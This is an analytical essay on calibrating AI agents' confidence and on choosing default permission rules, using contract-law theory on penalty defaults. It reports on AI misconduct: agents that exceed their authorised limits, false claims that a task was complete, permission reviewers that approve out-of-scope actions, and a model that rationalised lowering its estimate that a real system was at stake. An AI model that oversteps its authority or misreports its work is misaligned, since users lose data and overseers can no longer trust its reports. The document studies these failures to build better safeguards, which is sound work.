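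Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the code was correct, cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. It also roughly doubled the cost of a review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates equally on good and bad code. A simple statistical correction of that model's original estimates brought the ECE down to 0.01, but such a correction can't improve how well the estimates rank good code above bad. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates would mostly be near the average success rate of 35%, so the agent would ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing.

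A better decision rule won't fix inflated estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model had an even chance of being able to do each job. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so they accepted too many jobs. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the jobs, and its profits rose even though it became no better at telling which ones it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs and roughly broke even.

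The timing of the estimate also matters. Halfway through the research tasks, the agents that Li and colleagues tested were 77% confident on average but went on to succeed 31% of the time. None of the methods had an average AUROC above 0.60 at that point. A rule that flagged every run with a confidence below 90% caught 96% of the failures, but the runs it flagged failed barely more often than runs overall (64% versus 62%). The researchers attribute this to agents often abandoning one line of search for another, which makes their confidence in the first irrelevant. On command-line tasks, where earlier commands constrain later ones, the halfway AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78.

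One recommendation is to wait until a research agent has finished and restart it if its final confidence is low. That suits an agent that only reads, but a payments agent has already paid by the time it finishes, so it needs a good estimate of its confidence just before the payment.

Training can improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model on household tasks in a text-based game, scoring the confidence it stated at each step against whether the whole attempt succeeded. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. It also got better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but not at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Such an estimate can help decide who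 should take on a task, but not when to interrupt it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a simple, separate model to features of the agent's whole run without changing the agent, which improved both calibration and ranking across eight benchmarks.

An agent's estimates can be too pessimistic. In *AgentTime* (2026), three recent models predicted how long each of 222 tasks would take them. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, but the actual medians were 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

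### Misreading evidence in the middle of a task

An agent can also misjudge good evidence because of what it has already done. Anthropic describes such a case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The instructions for a security exercise told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, but the model kept concluding that the real systems it reached were simulated.

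Anthropic later showed the output of each tool call to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the run, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning about 1% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly and nobody had asked the model during the run. A better comparison comes from an unreleased research model that spent part of a similar exercise trying to work out whether its surroundings were real. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy read 66% that way.

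The misjudgement grew as the run went on. Anthropic replayed the record of Mythos 5's run, paused it at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. About 180 actions later, the share had fallen to about 15%, although signs that the systems were real had accumulated. Reminders of what the task covered also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had read the reminder three turns earlier.

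In one replay, the model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, with no new evidence. For an action that could seriously harm outsiders, 5% is far above any reasonable threshold, and software that had recorded the first answer could have stopped the action. An agent that can revise its estimate after learning what the estimate implies shouldn't also apply the threshold.

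Anthropic first explained the behaviour using the model's stated beliefs, but now says it should have avoided such strong claims. Its newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, had the lowest rates of biased reasoning in a separate test.

Coding agents that control robots make a similar mistake. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code claimed that the task was complete at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9% of its own. The final images the agent had already received were enough on their own to recognise 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

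These results favour getting the estimate from a fresh copy of the model that sees the evidence but not the history. This is only a partial remedy, because the fresh copies that reviewed finished code for Kaddour and colleagues were still far too confident. Removing the history helps only when the history caused the misreading.

### What to measure before deployment

Before an agent goes live, its designers should plot three curves.

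| Curve | What to plot | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Actual rate of harm against estimated probability of harm | Whether estimates just above and below the threshold are on the correct side |
| Escalation | Share of actions the agent asks about against the actual rate of harm | The threshold that the agent really uses |
| Cost | Total cost of reviews and harm against the threshold | Whether a different threshold would be cheaper, given the agent's actual estimates |

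They should draw each curve separately for each type of action, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, as GPT-5-mini's did. They should also separate short tasks from long ones and, in long tasks, take estimates at several points, including just before any action that changes something. Lin and colleagues found that pooling everything can hide overconfidence that appears only late in a run.

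The best test cases are past tasks from the company's own records whose outcomes are known. The agent should work on copies of the real systems, with the same prompt, tools and level of reasoning that it will have in use. Designers should include extra cases of rare, risky tasks, then weight the results to reflect how often those tasks normally occur. Some cases should have a probability of harm close to the threshold, because an agent that invents its estimates can still do well on easy cases. Others should leave out information that the agent needs, to test whether it asks or makes something up. For a sample of long runs, designers can also give the evidence to a fresh copy of the agent and compare its estimate with the original agent's.

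The number of cases to check depends on the threshold. If a reviewer checks 600 routine payments and finds none harmful, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. At $5 per payment, the review costs $3,000. For the threshold of one in ten million in the database example, the same confidence would require about 30 million cases without a failure.

Designers should repeat the measurements whenever the model, its prompt, its tools, its level of reasoning or the mix of tasks changes. Results from a related model are no substitute, since the implied thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 percentage points apart. If only the cost of a review or of the harm changes, the company can keep its reliability curve and calculate a new threshold. But if the agent's prompt states those costs, changing them changes the prompt, so the measurements should be repeated.

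## Choosing the rule that applies when permission is unclear

An agent can know every fact about an action and still not know whether it is allowed to take that action. Suppose the payments agent finds a genuine invoice due in six weeks, and the supplier offers a discount for paying early. Nobody has told the agent whether it may pay before the due date. Studying the invoice more closely won't answer that question, so Pochampally treats missing permission as a separate reason to ask.

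An agent will do something when permission is unclear, so designers who never choose a default rule still end up with one. Craswell (1998) makes the same point about courts in *Contract Law*. A court that refused to enforce any incomplete contract would be applying the default rule that incomplete contracts create no obligations.

If nobody chooses a rule for unclear permission, the agent falls back on its default behavior. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks with defined limits on the agent's authority, and the agents exceeded those limits in 19.2% of cases. They overstepped about as often when no direct harm followed, so a threshold based only on harm would miss many of these actions. Ordinary task pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did.

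Courts have been deciding what silence means for much longer than software designers have, and one of their best-known rulings on it came from a dispute about a late delivery.

### A broken crankshaft

In 1853, the crankshaft of the steam engine at a flour mill in Gloucester broke. The owners, the Hadleys, had no spare, so they paid the carrier Pickford & Co. to deliver the broken shaft to engineers in Greenwich, who needed it as a pattern for a new one. The carrier's neglect delayed the delivery by several days, during which the mill stood idle, and the Hadleys sued for their lost profits.

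A jury found for the owners, but in *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854) the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial. The court held that someone who breaks a contract must pay for losses that arise naturally from the breach, and for any others that both sides could reasonably have expected when they made the contract. It reasoned that most millers who send off a shaft don't have to stop work, because they may well have a spare, so the carrier had no reason to expect the stoppage unless the owners mentioned it. According to the printed report of the case, the owners' employee did tell the carrier's clerk that the mill had stopped, but the court reasoned as though the clerk knew only that the shaft was broken and that the customers were millers.

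Under this rule, a customer who says nothing gets compensation only for ordinary losses. A customer with more at stake can say so before the carrier sets off, and the two can agree on more careful handling, a higher price and fuller compensation.

### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

The usual way to fill a gap in a contract is to supply the term most parties would have chosen, called a majoritarian default. Craswell gives two economic arguments for it. First, some events are so unlikely that writing a term for them costs more than it is worth. Parties will leave the default in place whatever it is, so it should be a good one. Second, for more likely events, a default that suits most parties saves them the trouble of writing their own.

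In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes set a penalty default, a rule that at least one party will want to speak up and replace.

Their clearest example is the zero-quantity rule in American sales law. If a buyer and seller forget to state a price, a court can supply a reasonable one. If they forget to state a quantity, the court will generally refuse to enforce the contract, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Hardly anyone signs a contract to buy nothing, so this can't be what the parties wanted. Ayres and Gertner explain the difference by who can find the missing information, and how easily. A court can look up a market price, but only the parties know how many goods the buyer wanted, and they could have written the number down with almost no effort. The rule gives them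 a reason to do so and saves the court from working it out later.

The right default also depends on why the contract has a gap. Parties may leave a term out because drafting it takes time and money. A majoritarian default helps them by making the drafting unnecessary. But a party may also stay silent strategically, because revealing what it knows would make the whole deal more valuable but reduce its share. For example, a shipper with valuable cargo might keep quiet to avoid a higher price. A default that already gives this shipper full protection removes any reason to disclose the cargo's value.

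When one party stays silent strategically, Ayres and Gertner want the penalty to fall on the better-informed party. A carrier, for example, can't reveal a loss it doesn't know about. If the law penalised the carrier for the shipper's silence, the carrier would have to guess the loss or question every customer.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, add silence from inattention, where nobody thought about the issue. They also distinguish parties who agreed on a point but didn't bother to write it down from parties who knew they disagreed and signed anyway. Where the parties disagreed, a court has no shared intention to recover, however good its methods.

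### What silence costs a carrier

An example shows how a penalty default can save money. A carrier can give a shipment special care for $6, which cuts the chance of delay from 10% to 2%. A delay costs most shippers $50 but costs one shipper in ten $500. The carrier can't tell the two kinds of shipper apart, and competition keeps its prices equal to its costs. The figures below leave out the basic cost of transport.

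| | Ordinary shipper | High-loss shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shippers | 90% | 10% |
| Loss from a delay | $50 | $500 |
| Expected loss without special care | $5 | $50 |
| Special care plus the remaining expected loss | $7 | $16 |

Special care is a waste for ordinary shippers, since it costs $6 and prevents only $4 of expected loss. For high-loss shippers it prevents $40. If the carrier knew who was who, it would give special care only to the high-loss shippers, and the average cost would be

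0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $16 = $6.10.

Suppose the default rule makes the carrier liable for the full loss. The average loss from a delay is $95 (0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $500), so special care saves the carrier an average of $7.60 per shipment. That is more than the $6 special care costs, so the carrier gives it to everyone. The average cost rises to $7.90, which is $1.80 more than necessary. The high-loss shippers don't want to correct this, because each pays $7.90 for protection that costs the carrier $16. Economists call this pooling, because both types of shipper stay silent and look alike.

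Now suppose the default caps liability at $50, roughly as in *Hadley*. A carrier that hears nothing gives no special care and charges $5. A high-loss shipper who stays silent pays that $5 and bears a 10% chance of losing the remaining $450, for an expected total of $50. By declaring the true loss, the shipper can buy special care and full compensation for $16, saving $34. Ordinary shippers have no reason to declare, so the carrier can now tell the two types apart, and the average cost falls to $6.10.

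The default also determines who has to negotiate. Under full liability, an ordinary shipper could offer to accept a $50 cap in return for a lower price, but would save only $2.90. If making the offer took $3 worth of time, no ordinary shipper would make it. Under the cap, only one shipper in ten has to negotiate, and each has $34 to gain.

In this example, the penalty default is worthwhile only if a declaration costs less than $18. If a declaration cost $20, high-loss shippers would still make one, because they gain $34 from it. But the declarations would raise the average cost by $2 to $8.10, which is more than the $7.90 it costs to treat every shipment as valuable.

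### Who knows what when an agent acts

The user of an agent is in the shipper's position because they know which files they care about and what they meant by "old branches". The agent can take more care by checking or asking, but it can't tell from a vague request whether this user is unusual.

Anthropic chose a strict default for Claude Code's auto mode. The user's messages determine what the agent may do, and Anthropic says that "everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise." A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them unless the user says so, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as permission to start fixing things.

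*Hadley* also penalises the customer for staying silent, but much more heavily than Anthropic's rule does. Applied literally to agents, *Hadley* would let the agent proceed with ordinary care and leave the user to bear any unusual loss they hadn't mentioned. A user who forgot to say that a branch held the only copy of a month's work would lose that work, whereas a user who forgets to authorise a deletion under Anthropic's rule loses a few minutes. Craswell counts forgetting to replace the default among the drawbacks of penalty defaults, and with agents it is probably the most common reason for silence. That favours blocking the action, as long as the delay does little damage.

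The user is only one of the parties who may know something that the others need.

| Who knows more | What they know | What silence means under a strict default | What silence costs them | What speaking up reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the request was meant to cover | The agent may do only what the request clearly covers | A blocked or delayed task | The limits of the request |
| Deployer, the company that sets up the agent | Who may approve what, and which systems are shared | The agent has only a narrow set of permissions | An agent that keeps stopping | The company's approval policy |
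| Developer, the company that makes the agent | How the agent fails in tests | The developer answers for the harm | Liability | Known faults and safe uses |
| Agent | What it has found and what it is about to do | The action stays unapproved | A block and another attempt | The exact target and effect |

Users rarely have a strategic reason to hide their wishes from their own agent. Those who leave out limits usually haven't thought of them or don't want to type them. The strategic silence that worried Ayres and Gertner is more likely between companies and their customers. A developer may prefer not to advertise how much its agent does without asking, and an employee may avoid asking whether they are authorized to approve a payment because the answer could be no.

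Craswell describes how penalty defaults can also correct a mistaken belief about the default itself. Suppose the law gives buyers little compensation for a faulty product, but buyers think it gives them a lot. The seller knows the truth and has no reason to correct them. If the law instead sets the default compensation high, a seller who wants to pay less has to say so in the contract, where the buyer can see it. The same approach would help a customer who wrongly believes that an agent always asks before deleting anything. If asking is the default, a developer that wants the agent to delete without asking has to get the customer's agreement, and the customer learns how the agent works.

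The penalty also has to fall on the person who has the information. When auto mode blocks an action, it first sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. It stops and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This avoids many interruptions and works well if there is a safer way to do the task. But it does little to obtain permission that the user would gladly have given, because the user may never be asked.

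*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes PAuth, a system that checks whether each operation follows from the user's task and opens a permission dialog with the user whenever it blocks one. An agent can avoid many of these dialogs by replacing indirect references in the task with specific ones before submitting it. For example, it could look up the amount on an invoice and change "pay the latest invoice" to "pay $640 to this supplier". Designers who want fewer interruptions therefore have a reason to make the agent spell out what it is going to do.

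A default can also apply between agents. *Removable Defects* (2026) presents a protocol in which each agent publishes a list of the types of task it can do, and anything not on the list is outside its competence. An optional field states whether the agent passes other tasks to its owner, offers them on a market or declines them. The protocol is a design without deployment data, and it doesn't specify how an agent should recognise that a task is outside its list. Every default for unclear permission has this gap, since it applies only when the agent or its reviewer recognises that permission is unclear.

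### Stating permission beforehand or working it out afterwards

The zero-quantity rule suggests a test for agents. If a user can state a permission more easily than someone else can reconstruct it, the agent should treat silence as a no. If the answer is easy to find from context, as a market price is, the agent can fill the gap itself. For example, a coding agent doesn't need to ask whether a project indents with tabs or spaces, because the existing files show this, but it can't tell from those files which experiments the user still needs.

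Arbel and Hoffman measured how well readers can reconstruct what people left unsaid. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and described a situation in which the term would matter. Readers then had to predict the hidden term. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate of guessing, and lawyers were right 59% of the time. Large language models were right 88% of the time.

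The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that around two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one third from the wording of the particular contract. Guessing is therefore most accurate when a majoritarian default would also have given the right answer, and least accurate for people whose wishes are unusual.

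The cost of reconstruction includes the cost of wrong guesses. If 12% of guesses are wrong, asking a $5 question is cheaper than guessing when a wrong guess costs more than about $42. If 40% are wrong, as with the unusual contracts, the threshold is $12.50. An agent's error rate could be quite different from either, but the calculation is the same.

Agents usually have less guidance than the readers of a contract. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and Qwen Code (Alibaba's). The agents had to do 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling computing jobs and deleting old files, based on requests that often left the limits vague. A user might ask the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, when the benchmark's answer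 key allowed it to remove only the user's own.

The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond those limits and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones. In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit crossed appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Even a more capable reviewer can't read a limit that is missing from both, and stronger models did not consistently do better. Telling the reviewer who owned each file didn't reliably help either, because ownership matters only if someone has said that the agent must leave other people's files alone.

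The researchers then added one sentence to each request. One of these sentences allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the authentication component. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, they made fewer errors of both kinds.

| Reviewer | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
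|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Moving a threshold usually reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Here both fell because the reviewers had information they had lacked before, although the drop in Codex's false alarms could be chance. The agents also behaved better when they had the limits from the start. Across 384 new runs, none proposed an action outside those limits. The share of jobs that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which was held back partly by blocked attempts to write to its memory files.

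This strongly supports stating permission beforehand, but it shows the most that such statements can achieve, because they came from the answer key and were therefore complete and correct. Nobody measured how much work it would take users to write them. Still, eight statements were enough for all 128 jobs. A rule such as "only my own files, and only in the development environment" takes a minute to write and can apply for months. Even a carefully drafted policy may cost only a few cents per action when spread over hundreds of actions.

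Naming the target also helps. Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action when the request named the exact item. When the request gave only a broad range and didn't say "my", Claude Code proposed one in 31% of requests and Codex in 75%.

### When the default should be strict

A developer often has to choose one default for many customers who want different things. Suppose it sells the payments agent to 100 companies, and a fraction *q* of them would object to a particular action. An objecting company loses *L* if the agent goes ahead. A company that wants the action can authorise it at a cost of *s*.

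Under a permissive default, the agent goes ahead everywhere, and the average cost per company is *q* × *L*. Under a strict default, the companies that want the action have to authorise it, which costs (1 − *q*) × *s* on average. The strict default is cheaper when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *s*, which is the same as *q* > *s* / (*s* + *L*).

When the burden of authorising an action is much smaller than the loss, this is close to *s* / *L*, the same form as the threshold for asking.

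For example, suppose authorising early payment takes $20 of a manager's time, and a company that doesn't want early payment loses $1,000 to overdraft charges before someone notices and forbids it. The strict default is cheaper if *q*, the share of companies that object, is above about 2%. If five of the 100 companies object, the permissive default costs them $5,000 in total, while the strict default costs the other 95 a total of $1,900. The developer should therefore make the agent wait for permission, even though 95% of customers want early payment.

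Now suppose the agent can fill in missing invoice numbers on payment records. A company that dislikes this spends $5 to undo the change and switch the feature off. Because that cost is so low, the permissive default is cheaper unless more than 80 companies object.

Comparing how many people prefer each default is therefore not enough, as Ayres and Gertner recognised. The choice depends on the number of people on each side multiplied by how much the wrong default would harm each of them. A permissive default is most clearly right when nearly everyone wants the action and the rest can easily undo it. For example, auto mode allows most edits to files inside a project without review because users can inspect and reverse them through version control.

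The calculation for early payment assumes that companies notice the strict default and replace it. If 40 of the 95 forgot to replace it, and each missed $100 in discounts, the strict default would cost $5,100, slightly more than the permissive one. The agent can prevent most of this loss by asking each company once, when its first invoice with a discount arrives, and remembering the answer. At that point the company has a reason to care about the question.

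It also assumes that the people who choose the default bear the losses it causes. Craswell notes that the rule the parties would choose may not be the best one if it affects outsiders, so *L*, like *H*, has to include outsiders' losses.

Reversibility is a reason to be permissive when nobody has set a limit, but it doesn't override a limit that someone has set. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with stated limits, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as medium in risk and approved 16 of them, even though it had rated all 30 as poorly authorised. Its reasons for 15 of those approvals mentioned that the action was reversible, small or limited in extent. A designer can avoid this by making the software check stated limits first and consider the size of the possible harm only for actions that those limits leave open.

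Designers can also tailor the default to different customers or situations. Craswell warns that tailored rules take more work to write and that it is hard to predict how vague ones will apply. "Ask if the action seems significant" could cover every case, but neither the user nor the designer can predict what the agent will do. "Ask before deleting anything that another person created" will sometimes be too strict, but users can learn it and make exceptions.

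Those exceptions need their own rule, called an altering rule, which sets out what a party must do to replace a default. If almost anything counts as permission, the altering rule can undo a strict default. When a user switches to auto mode, Claude Code keeps narrow permissions they granted earlier, such as permission to run a code formatter, but drops ones that let the agent run arbitrary commands. Otherwise a broad permission once granted to save clicks would exempt the most dangerous commands from review. Under a good altering rule, the user must name the action and its limits, as the added sentences in the experiment by Yang and colleagues did, but need not fill in a form for every file.

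### Defaults for developers and governments

Penalty defaults could also apply to companies that make AI systems. Yew and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *A Penalty Default Approach to Preemptive Harm Disclosure and Mitigation*, propose using them to get harms disclosed and reduced in advance. A developer that has tested its system is likely to know more about its faults than customers or regulators do. Like the high-loss shipper, it has a motive to stay silent, because it may lose sales by describing those faults.

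Suppose a fault will cause $5 million of harm, and disclosing it would cost the developer $1 million in sales. If the developer has to pay for 10% of the harm either way, silence costs it $500,000 and disclosure costs $1.5 million, so it does better to stay silent. Now suppose the law makes it pay for all the harm from undisclosed faults but only 10% of the harm from disclosed ones. Silence now costs $5 million, while disclosure still costs $1.5 million, so the developer discloses the fault and customers can protect themselves. The rule would also give developers a reason to look for faults they don't yet know about, though it might tempt them to bury the important ones in a long list of everything that could go wrong.

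It is unclear whether any regulator or company has taken up Yew and Hadfield-Menell's proposal. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recommends a similar structure for the US government, in which Congress would designate certain high-risk government uses of AI and prohibit them by default. The president would need approval from Congress to lift the prohibition. If the president stayed silent, the executive branch would go without the system it wanted. But unlike a shipper who declares a valuable cargo and pays the higher price, the president could disclose all the relevant information and still be refused.

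## When a strict default fails to bring out information

A penalty default brings out information only if the party who has it does better by disclosing it. In the carrier example, the high-loss shipper saved $34 by declaring its true loss. But that example, like the standard economic account of *Hadley*, assumed that every delay causes a loss and that shippers differ only in the size of the loss. Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, argued that these assumptions hide a reason to stay silent.

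### Why a high-risk party may say nothing

A failed delivery doesn't always cause a loss. Adler imagines a mechanic working on the mill while the crankshaft is in transit. If the mechanic gets the mill running, the late shaft costs the owners little or nothing. Some businesses can cope in this way and others can't, so a high-risk shipper is probably more likely than others to lose anything at all, and loses more when it does.

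A cap on compensation limits how much the carrier pays for each loss, but not how often it pays. A high-risk shipper that doesn't ask for fuller cover will claim up to the cap more often than other customers, and the carrier spreads the cost of those claims over everyone. If the shipper does ask, it reveals that its losses are both larger and more frequent, and the carrier charges it for both.

In Adler's illustration, a failed delivery gives a low-risk shipper a 60% chance of losing $100 and a high-risk shipper a 90% chance of losing $200. The default caps compensation at $100. To complete the calculation, suppose one shipper in ten is high-risk, 10% of deliveries fail with ordinary care, and special care, which costs $12, cuts failures to 2%. Competition again keeps the carrier's prices equal to its costs.

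| | Low-risk shipper | High-risk shipper |
|---|---|---|
| Share of shippers | 90% | 10% |
| Expected loss if the delivery fails | $60 | $180 |
| Expected compensation under the cap | $60 | $90 |
| Expected loss per shipment, ordinary care | $6 | $18 |
| Special care plus the remaining expected loss | $13.20 | $15.60 |

Special care lowers the total cost of each high-risk shipment by $2.40. But if every shipper stays silent, the carrier expects to pay an average of $63 per failed delivery and charges $6.30 per shipment. A silent high-risk shipper pays $6.30 and bears an expected $9 of uncompensated loss, for a total of $15.30. Declaring would cost it $15.60, so it stays silent even if a declaration takes no time.

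The high-risk shipper doesn't declare because the low-risk shippers subsidize it. It pays $6.30 for cover that costs the carrier $9, and the low-risk shippers make up the other $2.70. If it declared, it would gain $2.40 from better care but lose the $2.70 subsidy.

If everyone will stay silent anyway, the cap can do worse than full liability. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs $1.35 per shipment and cuts failures from 10% to 8%. It prevents $1.44 of loss per shipment on average, so it is worth taking. But under the cap, the carrier bears only $1.26 of that loss, so it won't take the precaution.

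Some high-risk shippers may declare while others don't. If special care cost $11.55, it would save a high-risk shipper $2.85, slightly more than the $2.70 subsidy, so some would declare. But each one that declares makes the silent group safer and lowers its price, which increases the subsidy for the high-risk shippers who stay silent. Declaring stops being worthwhile once about half have done it. Nothing in the model determines which half, and the carrier still can't treat silence as a sign of low risk. Adler concludes that a lawmaker would need to know how likely each type of party is to suffer each size of loss, which is much harder to find out than the average.

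Adler also considered paying a fixed sum for every failed delivery, whatever the actual loss. If that sum were $60, the average low-risk loss, a high-risk shipper would no longer collect more than anyone else. It would lose $18 by staying silent, so it would declare. But shippers who had lost nothing would have a reason to invent or exaggerate failures, and those who had lost $100 would be $40 short.

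A company that uses agents can create the same motive for silence. Suppose a team knows that one of its agent's tasks involves customer records. If disclosing this would make the security department review everything the agent does, the team may prefer to say nothing and accept an occasional block. The company can weaken that motive by limiting the extra review to the disclosed task.

### The replies and Adler's concession

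Ayres and Gertner replied to Adler in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, as did Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell, who had independently developed a similar theory of *Hadley*. According to Adler, in *Hadley reprise*, both pairs accepted that parties can stay silent together under a penalty default, but replied that this is not inevitable and may not be common. In *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information*, Bebchuk and Shavell (1999) call Adler's model a natural extension of their own and maintain that lawmakers should still consider these effects on information.

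Adler agreed "emphatically" that penalty defaults can work, perhaps in a broad range of circumstances. He argued that they are efficient in fewer cases than previous work had suggested, and that those cases are harder to identify. In an earlier draft he went further, suggesting that uncertainty about whether parties will speak up favours the traditional rule of choosing what they would have wanted. He later removed that remark, calling it glib.

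In the numerical example, whether a strict default leads the high-risk shipper to declare depends on how unusual the shipper is. If its possible loss is $500 instead of $200, staying silent costs it $42.30 and declaring costs $21, so it declares. The subsidy is still $2.70, but the uncompensated loss is far larger. A strict default is therefore good at getting information from people with very unusual needs, but it may fail with those whose needs are only somewhat unusual.

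### The dispute of 2006

Adler had also remarked in 1999 that nobody seemed to have fully described any rule besides the one in *Hadley* that would efficiently sort parties in this way. The legal scholar Eric Posner made a broader claim in the title of his 2006 paper, *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. In *On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* (2006), the economist Eric Maskin set aside the content of the law as an empirical matter and asked whether such rules have any theoretical justification.

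In *Ya-Huh*, Ayres (2006) answered Posner, whom he read as denying that penalty defaults exist, and Maskin, whom he read as apparently denying that they are efficient. The article's subtitle asserts that penalty defaults do exist and should, and Ayres discusses dozens of applications in scholarship and law. One disputed example is the rule that courts read an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it. The rule gives drafters a reason to be clear, but it may have other purposes, such as protecting the weaker party.

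Posner's objection matters less for agents than for courts, because an agent's designer can program a penalty default whether or not contract law contains one. Regulators can create them too. In the same symposium in the *Florida State University Law Review*, Bradley Karkkainen described environmental rules that apply only if a company fails to make its own satisfactory arrangements. Maskin's question still applies to agents, because a default that annoys users without getting information from them only makes the agent worse.

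In Oren Bar-Gill's contribution to the symposium, which models many kinds of buyer instead of two, the best cap on compensation was well above the average buyer's loss when communication was easy. With a cap at the average, many fairly ordinary buyers would have to speak up. An equivalent default for an agent would allow somewhat more than the typical user needs, so that only users with unusual needs have to do anything.

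### When opting out is too easy or too hard

In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) coined the term "altering rules" and argued that contract theorists had neglected these rules. Lawmakers who set them should weigh the effort of opting out of a default, the mistakes people make when opting out, and any harm to outsiders. A rule that minimises effort may allow more mistakes and more harm.

In the early-payment example, 95 of 100 companies want the agent to pay invoices early and would each gain $100 in discounts. The other five would each lose $1,000. Suppose that when opting out takes a single click, four of those five click without thinking.

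| What it takes to authorise early payment | Companies that authorise it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 99 | $4,000 |
| Naming the suppliers and a limit ($20 of a manager's time) | 95 | $1,900 |
| A legal review ($150) | 0 | $9,500 |

Nearly every company gives permission when it takes a single click, so a permission reveals almost nothing about which companies want early payment. Silence reveals nothing when permission requires a legal review, because every company stays silent. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow, in the 2006 symposium, describe parties in this situation as "stuck" in a default. Only the middle rule separates companies that want early payment from those that don't.

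Lawmakers sometimes make a default hard to opt out of on purpose. Ayres calls this a sticky default and recommends it where outsiders, or the parties themselves, need some protection but an outright ban would go too far. Claude Code treats data leaks similarly. In auto mode, its reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That extra effort seems reasonable for an action that could expose other people's data.

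A default can also be sticky because people don't know how to replace it. Ayres recalls repeatedly telling a server at a Thai restaurant that he wanted very spicy food and getting a moderately spicy dish. The server wouldn't say which words would have worked. A user whose agent is blocked for lack of permission has the same problem unless the message specifies what permission would be sufficient.

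Klass (2012), in *Interpretation and Construction in Altering Rules*, distinguishes altering rules that require a specific act, performed for its legal effect, from those that depend on what people's words and conduct ordinarily mean. Clicking "always allow" is a specific act. The user knows exactly how it will affect the prompts, but can click it without thinking. Auto mode relies more on ordinary meaning, since its reviewer reads the user's messages to decide what they authorised. Users don't have to learn special wording, but they can't be certain how the reviewer will interpret what they write.

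### "Always allow" buttons

Coding agents that ask before each command usually let users stop the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) to run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

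Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Permission to run Python includes permission to run a Python program that deletes the user's files. If these are percentages of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection.

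In contract theory terms, these users have pooled on the permissive side. Someone who wants the agent to run a project's tests and someone who wants no supervision at all can end up with the same Python rule. The prompt was an opportunity to learn which commands the user was comfortable with, but the rule shows only that the user wanted the prompts to stop.

Anthropic released the figures in an article arguing for auto mode, so it had an interest in showing that manual prompts work badly. Switching off the checks can also be sensible, for instance on a disposable machine that holds nothing of value, and Anthropic doesn't say where those sessions ran. Still, the default can't draw much information out of users in the quarter of sessions where it is switched off.

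The broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, which takes one keyboard shortcut. A company that wants a more persistent default can have its administrator set the starting mode for everyone.
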